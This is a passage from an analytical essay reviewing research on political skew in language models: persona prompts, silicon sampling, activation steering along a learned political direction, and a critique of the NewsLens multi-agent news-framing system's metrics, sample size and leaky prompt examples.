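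The specially trained models beat the search by only about one item, perhaps partly because they were largely repeating what partisans had written. About two-thirds of the completions behind the best result already appeared in the training tweets. This leaves little for the model to add, though it isn't a serious fault if the aim is to learn what partisans say. The persona prompt did nearly as well without any partisan training, but only with one of the four wordings.

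The evidence also comes from a narrow group, since most Democrats and Republicans don't follow several politicians on Twitter. Both models gave high ratings to Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate, and Jiang and colleagues think this is probably because Twitter users are unrepresentative. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) proposes training such models on posts from particular states, cities or congressional districts. Those models would have the same problem.

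### Algorithmic fidelity

Argyle, Busby and colleagues argued in *Out of One, Many* (2022) that a researcher doesn't need a separate model for each group. They claimed that GPT-3, trained on a vast mixture of text, contains many biases, and that a description of a person can select the bias of that person's group. They defined a model's "algorithmic fidelity" as how accurately its patterns of relationships between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds reflect those in real groups.

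They set four minimum requirements. People should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and should be able to infer the described person's background from the answers. The answers should follow naturally from the description, and should show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data.

Internet users don't represent the electorate, so Argyle and colleagues proposed "silicon sampling", which takes descriptions of people's backgrounds from a representative survey. The survey gives P(B), the share of people with background B, and the model estimates P(V|B), the probability that someone with that background casts vote V. The overall vote is the sum of P(V|B) × P(B) over all backgrounds.

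In an invented example, 80 percent of the training text comes from city dwellers, 30 percent of whom vote Republican, and 20 percent comes from rural people, 60 percent of whom vote Republican. Without a correction, the model would put the Republican vote at 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 36 percent. If the electorate is half urban and half rural, the corrected figure is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 45 percent. But this corrects only the sizes of the groups. If the model wrongly predicts that 40 percent of rural people vote Republican, the corrected estimate will be 35 percent, and the method will not reveal the mistake.

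To compare GPT-3 with people, Argyle and colleagues gave it the backgrounds of participants in a national election survey and had it complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for", and likewise for 2012 and 2020. Its predictions matched the participants' reported votes in 85 to 89 percent of cases, with correlations of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 for the three elections. The backgrounds included party and ideology, which made the task much easier. Agreement was 97 percent for strong partisans, 74 to 82 percent for weak ones and 53 percent, close to chance, for independents in 2020.

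GPT-3 slightly underestimated the Republican vote in 2012 and 2016 but overestimated it in 2020 (47.2 percent instead of 41.2), so its errors don't fit a constant lean to the left.

A second experiment was closer to interpretation. GPT-3 and real partisans each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Human judges thought about 61 percent of each kind of list came from people. They correctly identified the writer's politics for 60.1 percent of the human lists and 52.8 percent of GPT-3's. Guessing would have been right 33 percent of the time.

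### From a model's bias to a population

All these methods assume that when a model is trained on text written by a known group of people, the associations it learns from that text are evidence about the group. *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) states that beliefs drawn from a model generalise to real people if the model's fidelity is high, but that the inference is invalid if its fidelity is low.

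Garg and colleagues knew which decade each embedding's text came from, and Jiang and colleagues knew which accounts had written the tweets. Argyle and colleagues didn't know who had written their model's training text, so they used descriptions to pick out groups from the mixture. They therefore relied mostly on comparisons with surveys to check that the model's answers matched those groups. They say researchers must establish this fidelity for each topic and group before relying on a model.

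The inference is weaker still for a chatbot's default skew. Ceron and colleagues' results suggest that training does record political patterns in text, but nobody chose its writers to represent a population. A surplus of left-leaning documents may mean that left-leaning people write more, that their writing is easier to collect, or that the developers' filters keep more of it. The documents also come from different years, so researchers can't date a chatbot's associations as they can those in an embedding trained on one decade's books. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) argues that treating a model's answers as random draws from a well-defined population can be deeply misleading.

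Post-training weakens the inference further, because it changes the model's answers to suit its maker's aims. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three open models before and after post-training. The models answered 59 economic survey questions in assigned roles, such as a Democrat, a Republican or a Protestant. All three models gave answers closer to those of real people before post-training. The differences between groups were about 70 percent of their real size before post-training and roughly double their real size afterwards.

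If ideological lenses behave the same way, a chatbot's progressive and conservative readings will differ more than those of real partisans. But the experiment covered survey answers from models of up to 32 billion parameters. Grief-Albert and colleagues note that developers don't release the earlier versions of their leading models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on them.

Models retain information about groups after post-training. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked models directly what share of a group would choose each answer, the post-trained versions were generally more accurate. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found in *SimBench* that post-training improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them where people are divided, as they often are about politics. A researcher who wants to know what conservatives think may therefore do better to ask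 a chatbot for an estimate than to have it play a conservative many times and count the answers.

Two of the researchers who had argued against debiasing embeddings, Kozlowski and Evans, have become more cautious about chatbots. In *Simulating Subjects* (2025), they still see promise in using language models to simulate people from different cultures, but they identify nine traits likely to make the simulations unrealistic, including uniform answers and a bias towards socially acceptable ones.

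Garg and colleagues studied embeddings to learn about the text they were trained on, whereas Bose's NewsLens uses a model's bias to study a new article. Some of its results can be checked without inferring anything about a population. If a conservative lens flags that the wage story omits the views of the three councillors who voted no, anyone can check this by reading the story, whatever the source of the model's "conservatism". But the claim that conservatives would object to the omission needs evidence from conservatives.

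## Does a persona draw on the model's skew or on its knowledge of politics?

Where an ideological lens comes from affects which model a researcher should choose. If a conservative reading of the wage story comes from the model's skew, the researcher should look for strongly skewed models and avoid debiased ones. If it comes from the model's knowledge of conservatives, the researcher should look for a model with extensive knowledge of politics, and the skew is at best harmless.

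The argument for using skew as an instrument has five steps:

1. Language models lean politically, usually towards the centre-left.
2. They lean because they learned political habits of emphasis and judgement from their training text.
3. A persona prompt applies such habits to an article.
4. The model's lean therefore supplies the lens.
5. Two opposed lenses give different readings of one article, and the differences reveal its framing.

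The audits support the first step, and the correlation Ceron and colleagues found between training data and models' positions supports the second. Experiments have to settle the fifth. The fourth doesn't follow, because "habits" changes meaning between the second step and the third. In the second it means habits a model shows by default, and in the third it also includes habits the model shows only on request. Bose writes that NewsLens uses the skew "directly", but explains that its agents "are explicitly instructed to apply ideological lenses", and an instruction can bring out either kind of habit.

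To give both a progressive and a conservative reading of the wage story, a model needs knowledge of both traditions, but it doesn't need a lean. A centred model with a wide enough range could read the story in both roles. A left-leaning model whose training text contained no conservative writing could supply the progressive reading but would have to guess at the conservative one. A lean could still affect the readings, though how much is an empirical question.

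### How a persona prompt changes the next word

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It gives every candidate a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, write the calculation as

P(v) ∝ exp(u_v · r)

Here r is a list of numbers that the model computes from all the text so far, and u_v is a fixed list of numbers for the candidate word v. The model multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results to get the word's score. It then takes the exponential of each word's score and scales the results so that they add up to 1. A persona prompt is part of the text so far, so it changes r and therefore the scores, but it leaves every u_v unchanged. A user who mentions their politics in passing can change the scores in the same way.

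In an invented example, a model has written "The article tells us too little about the", and the next word can only be "workers", with a score of 2, or "owners", with a score of 1. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 10.1, so "workers" has a probability of 7.4 ÷ 10.1, or 73 percent. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, and equal scores would give each word 50 percent. Whichever word the model picks becomes part of the text, so the next few words will probably elaborate on it.

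A persona could push the gap up or down by a fixed amount from the model's default, or it could replace the default with the gap the model has learned for that type of person. The table shows the probability of "workers" for a push of 2 points and for a replacement that sets the gap at 2 points in either direction.

| Prompt | Left-leaning model | Centred model |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 73% | 50% |
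| Progressive, by push | 95% | 88% |
| Conservative, by push | 27% | 12% |
| Progressive, by replacement | 88% | 88% |
| Conservative, by replacement | 12% | 12% |

A persona might shift the model's own lean or replace it. If it only shifts the lean, the lean still affects both roles, so a left-leaning model gives a stronger progressive reading and a milder conservative one. The readings would depend only on the model's knowledge of politics if the persona replaced the lean entirely. A real model could fall anywhere between these two cases.

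### 200,000 invented people on the Political Compass

In *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models using Synthetic Personas*, Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues (2024) had four small open models take the Political Compass Test in the roles of 200,000 invented people. These personas came from PersonaHub, a collection of short machine-written descriptions of people such as historians, parents and sports coaches. Most personas landed in the left-libertarian quadrant, but not at the positions the models took without a persona. Their positions were also similar across models, which is a first hint that a persona replaces the model's own skew.

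The researchers then added the words "right authoritarian" or "left libertarian" to every description. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, a later study by the same group, repeated the test with cleaned-up descriptions and three much larger models. The table shows how far each label moved the average persona on the economic axis, where positive numbers are to the right.

| Model | "Left libertarian", 2024 | "Left libertarian", later study | "Right authoritarian", 2024 | "Right authoritarian", later study |
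|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −2.18 | +0.68 | +1.18 | +1.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.16 | −0.74 | +2.19 | +4.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.83 | +2.29 | +1.59 |
| Zephyr 7B | −1.99 | +1.12 | +1.60 | +1.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | | −1.02 | | +4.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | | −0.90 | | +5.20 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | | −1.77 | | +5.55 |

The right-wing label moved every model to the right in both studies. With the left-wing label, all four small models changed direction between the studies, so their results for that label are too unstable to support any conclusion. In 2024 Bernardelle and colleagues described the leftward shifts as more limited, but on this axis Mistral and Zephyr had moved further left than right.

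The large models are more consistent. The right-wing label moved them three to six times as far as the left-wing label did on the economic axis, and about three to four times as far on the social axis. A small trial with GPT-5.1 and 100 personas showed the same imbalance.

### A ceiling on the left, or a weaker conservative role?

Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that the models were already so far to the left that a left-wing label could move them only a little further. The large models' results fit a simple version of this explanation, in which each label moves the model to a position it has learned for that label. On the economic axis, the left-wing label moves Llama 3.1 70B's average persona 1.02 points to the left, and the right-wing label moves it 4.67 points to the right. The two labelled positions are therefore 5.69 points apart, and the average persona without a label starts 18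 percent of the way from the left-wing position to the right-wing one. The figures for the other two large models are 15 and 24 percent. On this explanation, the imbalance between the two shifts reflects where the personas start, which is a matter of skew, and not how well the model plays either role.

The conservative role could still be the weaker one, because how far a model's answers move doesn't show how realistic they are. A caricature who strongly agrees with every harsh statement would land further right than most real conservatives, and "right authoritarian" is already an extreme label. Agreement also counts as right-wing on more of the test's statements than it counts as left-wing, so a model that reacted to any forceful label by agreeing more often would drift to the right. That may be why three small models in the later study moved right when told to be left-libertarian, although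 nobody has tested this.

The results for unlabelled personas are better evidence of knowledge. In the later study, Llama 3.1's personas covered 35 percent of the compass at 8 billion parameters and 49 percent at 70 billion. Qwen2.5's coverage rose from 14 percent in the smaller model to 37 percent in the larger one. The larger models' personas still clustered on the left. Personas connected with business tended to land to the right of the average, and those connected with history to the left. The models had evidently learned which occupations and interests go with which politics, though some descriptions also contained political clues.

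### A political direction inside the model

Researchers can also look for political knowledge in a model's internal activity. Kim and colleagues asked three small open models to generate a statement by each of 552 American politicians, and recorded the activity just before the statement began. They then fitted linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the recorded values, to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score. This score is based on votes in Congress and runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

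Each probe used a single attention head, one of the many components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The best heads' predictions correlated at about 0.85 with the true scores of politicians not used to fit the probes. The models could have memorised those scores, so Kim and colleagues applied the same probes to prompts about 400 news outlets. The predictions still correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with human ratings of the outlets' slant.

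A politician's name in a prompt is a very short persona, so the experiment examined the models as they prepared to adopt 552 personas. The models placed left-wing and right-wing politicians on a common scale, which requires knowledge of both. This knowledge is separate from the models' own lean. When they wrote essays on political issues without a persona, each model's average essay fell on the liberal side of the midpoint.

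To test whether the scale affects what a model writes, Kim and colleagues pushed the activity along it with the formula

x′ = x + ασθ

where x is a head's activity, θ is the direction the probe found, σ is the usual amount of variation, and α sets the strength. Negative values of α push to the left and positive values to the right. When they altered 64 or more attention heads at once, the correlation between α and the slant of the resulting essays was 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for the other two models. The effect was most reliable on immigration and abortion. A single left–right line is probably too simple, and *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way of learning separate directions for several political dimensions.

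The political direction encodes detailed knowledge of who argues what. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find this direction in Llama 3.1 8B, then had the model complete the phrase "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would". The model cited an Economic Policy Institute study on the benefits for about 41 million workers when pushed to the left, and a study by the libertarian Cato Institute on the cost to the average family when pushed to the right. On other prompts, it attributed quotations to real people, usually on the matching political side, but Tam couldn't trace the quotations. A partisan reading produced this way could therefore contain invented evidence attributed to a plausible source.

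Tam also tried removing the direction, which should have made the model's answers neutral if its skew were simply its usual position along that direction. The model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with bland biography. But it completed "Medicare for All would" with a conservative claim about a step back for patient care, and "Repealing Obamacare would" with a liberal one about a public health crisis. Tam suggests that the skew may be spread throughout the model, that partisanship may take up more than one direction, or that later layers may restore what the intervention removed. Individual completions can't show which explanation is right, but these are a reason not to equate a model's skew with its partisan direction.

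### What a persona rearranges

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told eight open models to respond as "an American liberal Democrat" or "an American conservative Republican", and measured how the models represented 9,493 common words. In Llama 3.1 8B with no persona, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" had almost no correlation with its position between "good" and "bad" (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer to "liberal" were also nearer to "good" (0.75), and under the conservative persona, words nearer to "conservative" were nearer to "good" (0.79).

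Kozlowski and colleagues then trained separate word embeddings on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, using about 69 million words and word pieces for each side. They calculated how the relations between 33 scales, such as soft–hard and collective–individual, differed between the two embeddings, then did the same for the two personas. The two sets of differences had an average correlation of 0.64 across the models. A one-sentence instruction therefore shifted the models' associations in much the same direction as training on partisan text would have.

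This is the best evidence so far that the contrast between the two personas comes from knowledge of how each side writes. It can't rule out that the model still has a lean of its own, because the comparison subtracts the conservative persona's results from the liberal persona's, and a lean that affected both equally would cancel out.

The researchers also trained classifiers to tell from the model's internal activity whether it was treating a statement as true or an action as acceptable, and applied them to controversial cases. On moral questions, Llama 3.1 8B's judgments reversed almost completely between personas. Depending on the classifier, the median probability that it treated a conservative position as acceptable was 3 to 21 percent under the liberal persona and 67 to 97 percent under the conservative one. The persona had less effect on factual claims. Even under the conservative persona,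 the model treated many claims popular on the right as untrue, and it rarely denied climate change. This could be the default lean persisting under the persona, an effect of training for accuracy, or a correct prediction that many conservatives accept climate change.

### Steering a model while it judges a text

Zhang's (2026) University of Chicago master's thesis, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, comes closer to text analysis. Zhang asked three models whether each of 240 invented statements by politicians was biased towards the liberal or the conservative side, while pushing the models' activity to the left or right, as Kim and colleagues had.

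Pushing Llama 2 to the left made it label more of the same statements conservative, and pushing it to the right made it label more of them liberal. A skewed coder might have the same shifted zero point. Zhang tested five settings, which differed in how many attention heads were altered. Qwen2.5 shifted the same way as Llama 2 in four of them, and Llama 3.1 shifted the opposite way in four. A model's lean can therefore change how it labels text, but the direction of the lean doesn't reliably predict the direction of the change. The pushes were also strong enough that, at the highest strength, Llama 2 began to write incoherently when asked to rewrite a statement neutrally.

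Zhang then combined steering with a persona by asking the models to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump "as a liberal" or "as a conservative". The liberal persona chose Biden in all three models, however strongly Zhang steered them. Steering the conservative persona to the right moved it slightly that way in two models, but made it more likely to vote for Biden in Llama 2.

Zhang suggests that the persona prompt may fix the model's position too firmly for steering to move it, and that post-training may have made conservative answers less stable. The first explanation would amount to replacement, at least for the liberal role, while the second would mean a weaker conservative role. But a choice between two well-known candidates is a crude test, because the liberal answer is so predictable that the underlying scores might change considerably without changing the answer.

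### Three sources of lenses

Political skew is a model's default tendency, so strictly speaking a persona prompt doesn't use it, even if some of the skew affects the result. Two other ways of getting opposed readings do use it.

One way to get a political lean without prompting for it is to train copies of a model further on partisan text, as Jiang and colleagues did with tweets, but the researcher has then put the lean there. The other is to use models from different makers or countries as they are.

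Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, took the second approach. They asked 19 models, in up to six languages, to describe 3,991 political figures, with plain requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model then judged how favourable its description was to the person.

American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with some exceptions. Models also differed within a country. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with progressive values, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty. Even a single model's default assessments could change with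 the language of the prompt.

Buyl and colleagues don't call any of the models biased, because they think every idea of neutrality comes from a particular culture and ideology. Their method may understate the differences between the models, since a model that treats praise of a leader as normal might rate its own praise as neutral.

| Source of the lens | What differs between the readings | Does it use skew in the strict sense? | Main drawback |
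|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | The instruction | No | The role may be a caricature |
| Further training on partisan text | The added text | Yes, but a skew made for the purpose | Each side needs its own text and training |
| Models from different makers | The models' defaults | Yes, the skew they already have | The models also differ in ability and style |

Only the last method fits the phrase "using the skew". It would suit a news story about Hong Kong, which an American and a Chinese model could each describe without being given a role. It wouldn't work well for the wage story, because nearly all the models tested lean left on American questions, even the one that Gab built on conservative values. Anyone who wants a conservative reading of American news therefore has to prompt a model for it or train one to give it, and prompting costs much less.

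### An experiment to separate skew from knowledge

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) tested part of this by having a model play Republicans and Democrats in debates. The agents drifted towards the model's default views even when they talked only with their own side. The study then trained the model further to change its default views, and reran the debates with the same agent descriptions. The agents' behaviour changed too, and training towards one party had the opposite effect to training towards the other. The model had written all the extra training text itself, so its lean changed without any new outside information about politics.

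This is good evidence that skew can leak into a role over a long debate, and the same technique would show whether it does so in a single reading. Researchers could start with one open model and use its own writing to train three copies, one leaning left, one centred and one leaning right. To check that the copies still know the same things, the researchers could ask each to estimate how Democrats and Republicans answer survey questions. The copies would then analyse the same 200 news articles with no persona, as a progressive and as a conservative. Raters who didn't know which copy had written an analysis would score it from −100 (left) to 100 (right). The average scores might look like these invented ones:

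| Copy | No persona | Progressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | −30 | −64 | 44 |
| Centred | 0 | −62 | 50 |
| Right-leaning | 30 | −58 | 62 |

The carry-over is the share of the gap between the two copies' defaults that remains when both take on the same persona. It would be 0 percent if the persona fully replaced the defaults, and 100 percent if it shifted both copies by the same amount. Without a persona, the left-leaning and right-leaning copies are 60 points apart. They are 6 points apart as progressives, a carry-over of 10 percent, and 18 points apart as conservatives, a carry-over of 30 percent. With these numbers, both personas would draw mostly on the model's knowledge of politics, and the skew would distort the conservative one more.

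A second part would vary the knowledge and keep the lean constant. The researchers would train one centred copy on conservative commentary, with every piece labelled as such, and another on the same amount of non-political text. The labels should help the first copy learn conservative arguments without adopting them, but the researchers would need to confirm that its default lean hadn't changed. If the first copy then found more real omissions and loaded words than the second when both read as conservatives, the improvement would have come from knowledge.

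Llama 3.1 8B would be convenient for this, because the researchers could inspect its internal activity and Tam ran every experiment on a single graphics processor. They should also include a model of about 70 billion parameters, since the small models' responses to a left-wing label changed direction from one study to the next.

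## How does a system built on opposed ideological readers work?

NewsLens applies persona prompts to whole news articles. It produces two opposed readings of each article and a list of its omissions. Bose objects that most bias detectors only label an article as left or right. Such a label doesn't show where the slant is or what the article leaves out.

### Five agents

The system has five agents, which are separate runs of one model with different prompts. Each agent returns its answer in labelled fields so that a program can pass it on.

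| Agent | Role in the prompt | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Fact Verifier | Fact verifier | Core events, contested claims, omissions |
| Progressive Framing Analyst | "Left-wing political analyst" | The article's framing, loaded phrases, omissions, a critique |
| Conservative Framing Analyst | "Right-wing Conservative political analyst" | The same fields |
| Propaganda Detector | "Propaganda analysis expert" | A manipulation index from 0 to 1, and techniques with quotations |
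| Neutral Summarizer | "Neutral editor" | Agreed facts, left and right interpretations, a neutral summary, an omission map, a tip for readers |

The first four agents each read the article, and the Neutral Summarizer gets the article and their answers. The Summarizer's omission map has three lists, called "left-missing", "right-missing" and "both-missing". Bose considers the last list the most original part of the system, because it is meant to show blind spots that both political sides share. Each prompt contains one worked example of a complete answer.

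The two analysts never argue or see each other's readings, although Bose calls the system adversarial. Bose keeps them separate to get committed readings rather than hedged ones. Experiments with debating agents support this choice. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025), a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent debated for ten rounds. The Republican agents drifted towards the Democrats' positions, while the other two mostly kept their starting positions. In the early rounds, all three agents sounded further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. If one NewsLens analyst read the other's answer, the result might likewise depend on which went first.

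Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, compared groups of 25 agents with the same agents working alone. The agents had assigned views on contested topics and wrote ten rounds of replies. In 98 of 108 comparisons, the agents that read one another's replies ended with less varied views than the solitary agents. But the solitary agents saw only their own earlier replies, and the variance of their views still fell by 44 percent on average. Separating agents therefore doesn't guarantee that they keep their roles over many rounds, though the NewsLens analysts answer only once.

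### An article on Kashmir

Bose shows the system's output for one article, from the Indian outlet Republic World. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, mostly Hindu tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), the Indian authorities linked the attackers to an Islamist group based in Pakistan. On 7 May, India struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir that Chatham House's *Rising tensions resurface Pakistan’s credibility problem– and India’s backfiring policy on Kashmir* (2025) calls "alleged terror camps".

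The Fact Verifier listed as verified the claim that Indian forces had struck terror camps on the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. Its prompt gives it only the article, and the model dates from before the attack, so "verified" can mean little more than that the claim appears in the article. Chatham House uses the word "alleged", which is the caution one would want from a fact-checker here. The agent did mark "Pakistan-backed Lashkar-e-Taiba butchered pilgrims" as contested, because the article gave no evidence for the attribution. The printed output doesn't flag the word "pilgrims", although Human Rights Watch and Chatham House both describe the victims as tourists.

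The progressive analyst objected that the article's story of national sovereignty left out the cost to civilians, with no mention of Pakistani civilian casualties. It also wrote that the phrase "appeasement policies" was meant to arouse shame and anger, and that the article treated military action as self-evidently justified.

The conservative analyst saw a strong defence of sovereignty that supported the logic of deterrence, and it identified "decisive blow" as an appeal to pride. It criticised the article for giving no history of earlier cross-border incidents and for portraying objections from Congress, India's main opposition party, as treasonous rather than legitimate. A fair-minded conservative could make the second criticism, but so could the progressive analyst, and a Congress supporter certainly would, so it doesn't seem to owe much to the conservative role.

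The Propaganda Detector gave the article a manipulation index of 0.8, the highest in the study. The prompt simply asks the model for a decimal between 0 and 1, with no formula for calculating it. The detector also reported loaded language, an appeal to fear and a false dilemma. It is right about the false dilemma if the quotation is accurate, because the article apparently tells readers that they must either stand with India or enable Pakistan's "double game". But Bose gives two different wordings of the passage while describing the quotation as exact, so at least one of them must be inaccurate.

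The Neutral Summarizer then produced this omission map:

| List | Entries |
|---|---|
| Left-missing | The point of view of Pakistani civilians; what military action costs the economy |
| Right-missing | Earlier diplomacy across the border; the UN's attempts to mediate |
| Both-missing | Independent verification of casualty figures; long-term prospects for a diplomatic resolution |

It's hard to know what "left-missing" means here. In the prompt's example, the list contains the history of Pakistani militant groups, which a left-wing account might leave out. In the output, it contains the Pakistani civilian perspective, which the progressive analyst had just complained was missing. The list seems to have changed from facts the left ignores to facts the left wants included, so anyone who uses the map to learn about each side's blind spots could draw exactly the wrong conclusion.

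### Measuring disagreement by counting words

NewsLens measures how far the two analysts disagree with a Perspective Divergence Score. If L is the set of different words in the progressive framing and R is the set in the conservative one, the score is

1 − |L ∩ R| / |L ∪ R|

The top of the fraction is the number of words that appear in both framings, and the bottom is the number that appear in at least one. Identical sets of words score 0, and sets with no word in common score 1.

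Suppose the progressive analyst's framing of the wage story is "The article favours business owners over workers," and the conservative analyst's is "The article favours the mayor over business owners." Together the framings use eight different words and share all but "workers" and "mayor", so the score is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. That is low for two framings that describe opposite slants.

Suppose the second analyst had said, "Employers get more sympathy than staff." That means almost the same as the progressive framing, but the two share none of their 13 words, so the score would be 1 − 0/13 = 1, which indicates complete disagreement.

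Length also affects the score. If one framing has 5 distinct words and the other has 20, the score can't fall below 1 − 5/20 = 0.75, even if the longer framing contains every word of the shorter one. If a model writes more in one role than in the other, its two framings will appear to disagree.

Bose recognises the problem with paraphrases and would have preferred to compare sentence embeddings, which place sentences with similar meanings close together, but a software conflict prevented this. Embeddings would help with the second example but might not help with the first, because sentences that make opposite claims about the same subject often have similar embeddings. Human raters would be a better check on whether two readings conflict.

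Neither kind of score tests whether the analysts' readings are faithful to the article, since two analysts can disagree about things that aren't in it. In *Prompt-Response Semantic Divergence Metrics for Faithfulness Hallucination and Misalignment Detection*, Halperin (2025) proposes a measure of how much a model's answer differs in meaning from the text it was given. Comparing each reading with the article in a similar way could complement the divergence score.

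### Results from 15 articles

Bose ran NewsLens on 15 articles about Kashmir, Gaza, climate policy and Ukraine. The main model was a compressed version of Qwen2.5-3B, small enough to run on free hardware. Bose also ran the four Kashmir articles through the larger Mistral 7B.

With Qwen, articles from centrist outlets had the highest average divergence, at 0.907, compared with 0.888 for conservative outlets. Conservative outlets had the highest average manipulation index, at 0.6. Bose compared the groups with the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether scores in one group tend to be higher than those in another, and found no statistically significant differences. For divergence between conservative and centrist outlets, the p-value was 0.712, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 71 percent of the time.

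Bose reports this openly and calls the study a demonstration of feasibility, but the sample is even less adequate than Bose's calculation suggests. Bose estimates that 15 articles give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. That is about right for a single group of 15. If the 15 articles are split between two groups, the difference has to be about 1.5 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. The observed differences were 0.10 to 0.28.

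Bose recommends at least 50 articles for a replication, but two groups of 25 articles would reliably show only a difference of about 0.8 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.28 would take about 200 articles in each group.

The reported averages also don't match Bose's own table of articles. In that table, conservative outlets average about 0.76, not 0.888, and centrist ones about 0.82, not 0.907. The centrist outlets still score higher, but both reported averages are too high by about a tenth of the scale. Mistral's results have a similar problem. Bose reports an average of 0.729 for centrist outlets on Kashmir, but the only centrist outlet among the four is NDTV, which scored 0.566.

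A high score is also hard to interpret. Republic World's article had the highest manipulation index but a divergence of only 0.615 with Qwen, well below the average for either group. Perhaps the two analysts agree more about a strongly slanted article because its slant is obvious to both, while a balanced article leaves more room for disagreement. If so, divergence measures how open an article is to opposed readings rather than how biased it is. This is only a guess, since it rests on a word-counting score and 15 articles.

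### Removing an agent the analysts never hear from

To find out what the Propaganda Detector contributes, Bose removed it and ran Mistral on the four Kashmir articles again. The divergence scores changed as follows:

| Outlet | All five agents | Without the Propaganda Detector | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hindu | 0.813 | 0.807 | −0.006 |
| Republic World | 0.740 | 0.919 | +0.179 |
| NDTV | 0.566 | 0.895 | +0.329 |
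| Al Jazeera | 0.220 | 0.855 | +0.635 |

Bose writes that removing the detector consistently increased divergence, although The Hindu's score fell slightly. Bose suggests that the detector's findings give the Neutral Summarizer a common reference point, and that without them it describes the left and right interpretations in more divergent terms.

That explanation would work only if the score came from the Neutral Summarizer's descriptions. The score is supposed to compare the framings of the two analysts, which never receive the detector's output, so removing the detector should not have changed their framings or the score.

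The most likely explanation is that the analysts wrote different answers the second time. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and Bose set it to 0.2 for the analysts. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, any temperature above zero makes the choice of words a weighted random draw. An early difference can change the rest of the answer, and in a one-sentence framing a few words make a large difference to the score. Three of the four scores rose substantially, so something else may also have changed between the runs, but four articles are too few to tell.

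If this is mostly random variation, it is large enough to obscure the results. The scores changed by an average of 0.29, several times the gap of about 0.06 between centrist and conservative outlets. The Hindu went from the highest score of the four to the lowest. Qwen might be more consistent than Mistral, but only repeated runs could show that.

The same problem affects the comparison between models. Bose counts a score as stable if Qwen and Mistral differ by less than 0.15 and give the same manipulation index. The Republic World article met both conditions, with a difference of 0.125, and Bose concludes that the scores are most reliable for strongly slanted articles. But Mistral's score for that article changed by 0.179 when Bose removed the detector. Because this change is larger than the difference between the two models, that difference is weak evidence that the score is stable.

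### Answers already in the prompt

Bose says that the worked examples in the prompts come from a neutral topic outside the test articles, to prevent contamination. The printed examples, however, are about an attack that killed 26 tourists on 22 April and India's response to it. That is the subject of the four Kashmir articles. Several of the findings about Republic World closely resemble the examples:

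| Agent | Example in the prompt | Output for Republic World |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive analyst | No mention of Pakistani civilian casualties | No mention of Pakistani civilian casualties from Indian strikes |
| Conservative analyst | History of cross-border terrorism ignored | No historical context of previous cross-border incidents |
| Propaganda Detector | "murderers who target civilians" | "murderers who target civilians with impunity" |
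| Neutral Summarizer, both-missing | Independent casualty verification | Independent verification of casualty figures |
| Neutral Summarizer, both-missing | Long-term diplomatic resolution prospects | Long-term diplomatic resolution prospects |

The last two rows are the most damaging because Bose presents these omissions as the main result of the omission analysis. They are the only two entries in the example's both-missing list. Bose reports that they turned up consistently in the Kashmir articles, as one would expect if the model was copying them from the example.

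These omissions may be real, since an article can fail to mention Pakistani casualties whether or not the prompt suggests it. But the output can't show that NewsLens found the omissions by reading the article. If the phrase that the Propaganda Detector quotes is in the article, the prompt included part of the answer. If it isn't, the model used its instructions to make up a quotation.

Small models are known to copy from their prompts. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, gave models a few worked examples of simple tasks, such as counting the vowels in a word. The models often repeated an answer from the examples instead of working out a new one, and smaller models were especially prone to this. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, tested four small Qwen2.5 models. The 3B model, which NewsLens uses, repeated material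 from the prompt far more than the smaller and larger ones. When told that a cake had tangerine orange icing, for instance, it made the candles tangerine orange too. Smilga could not explain why this model stood out, and short completions about colours are very different from news analysis, but the model was an unlucky choice for NewsLens, whose prompts contain answers.

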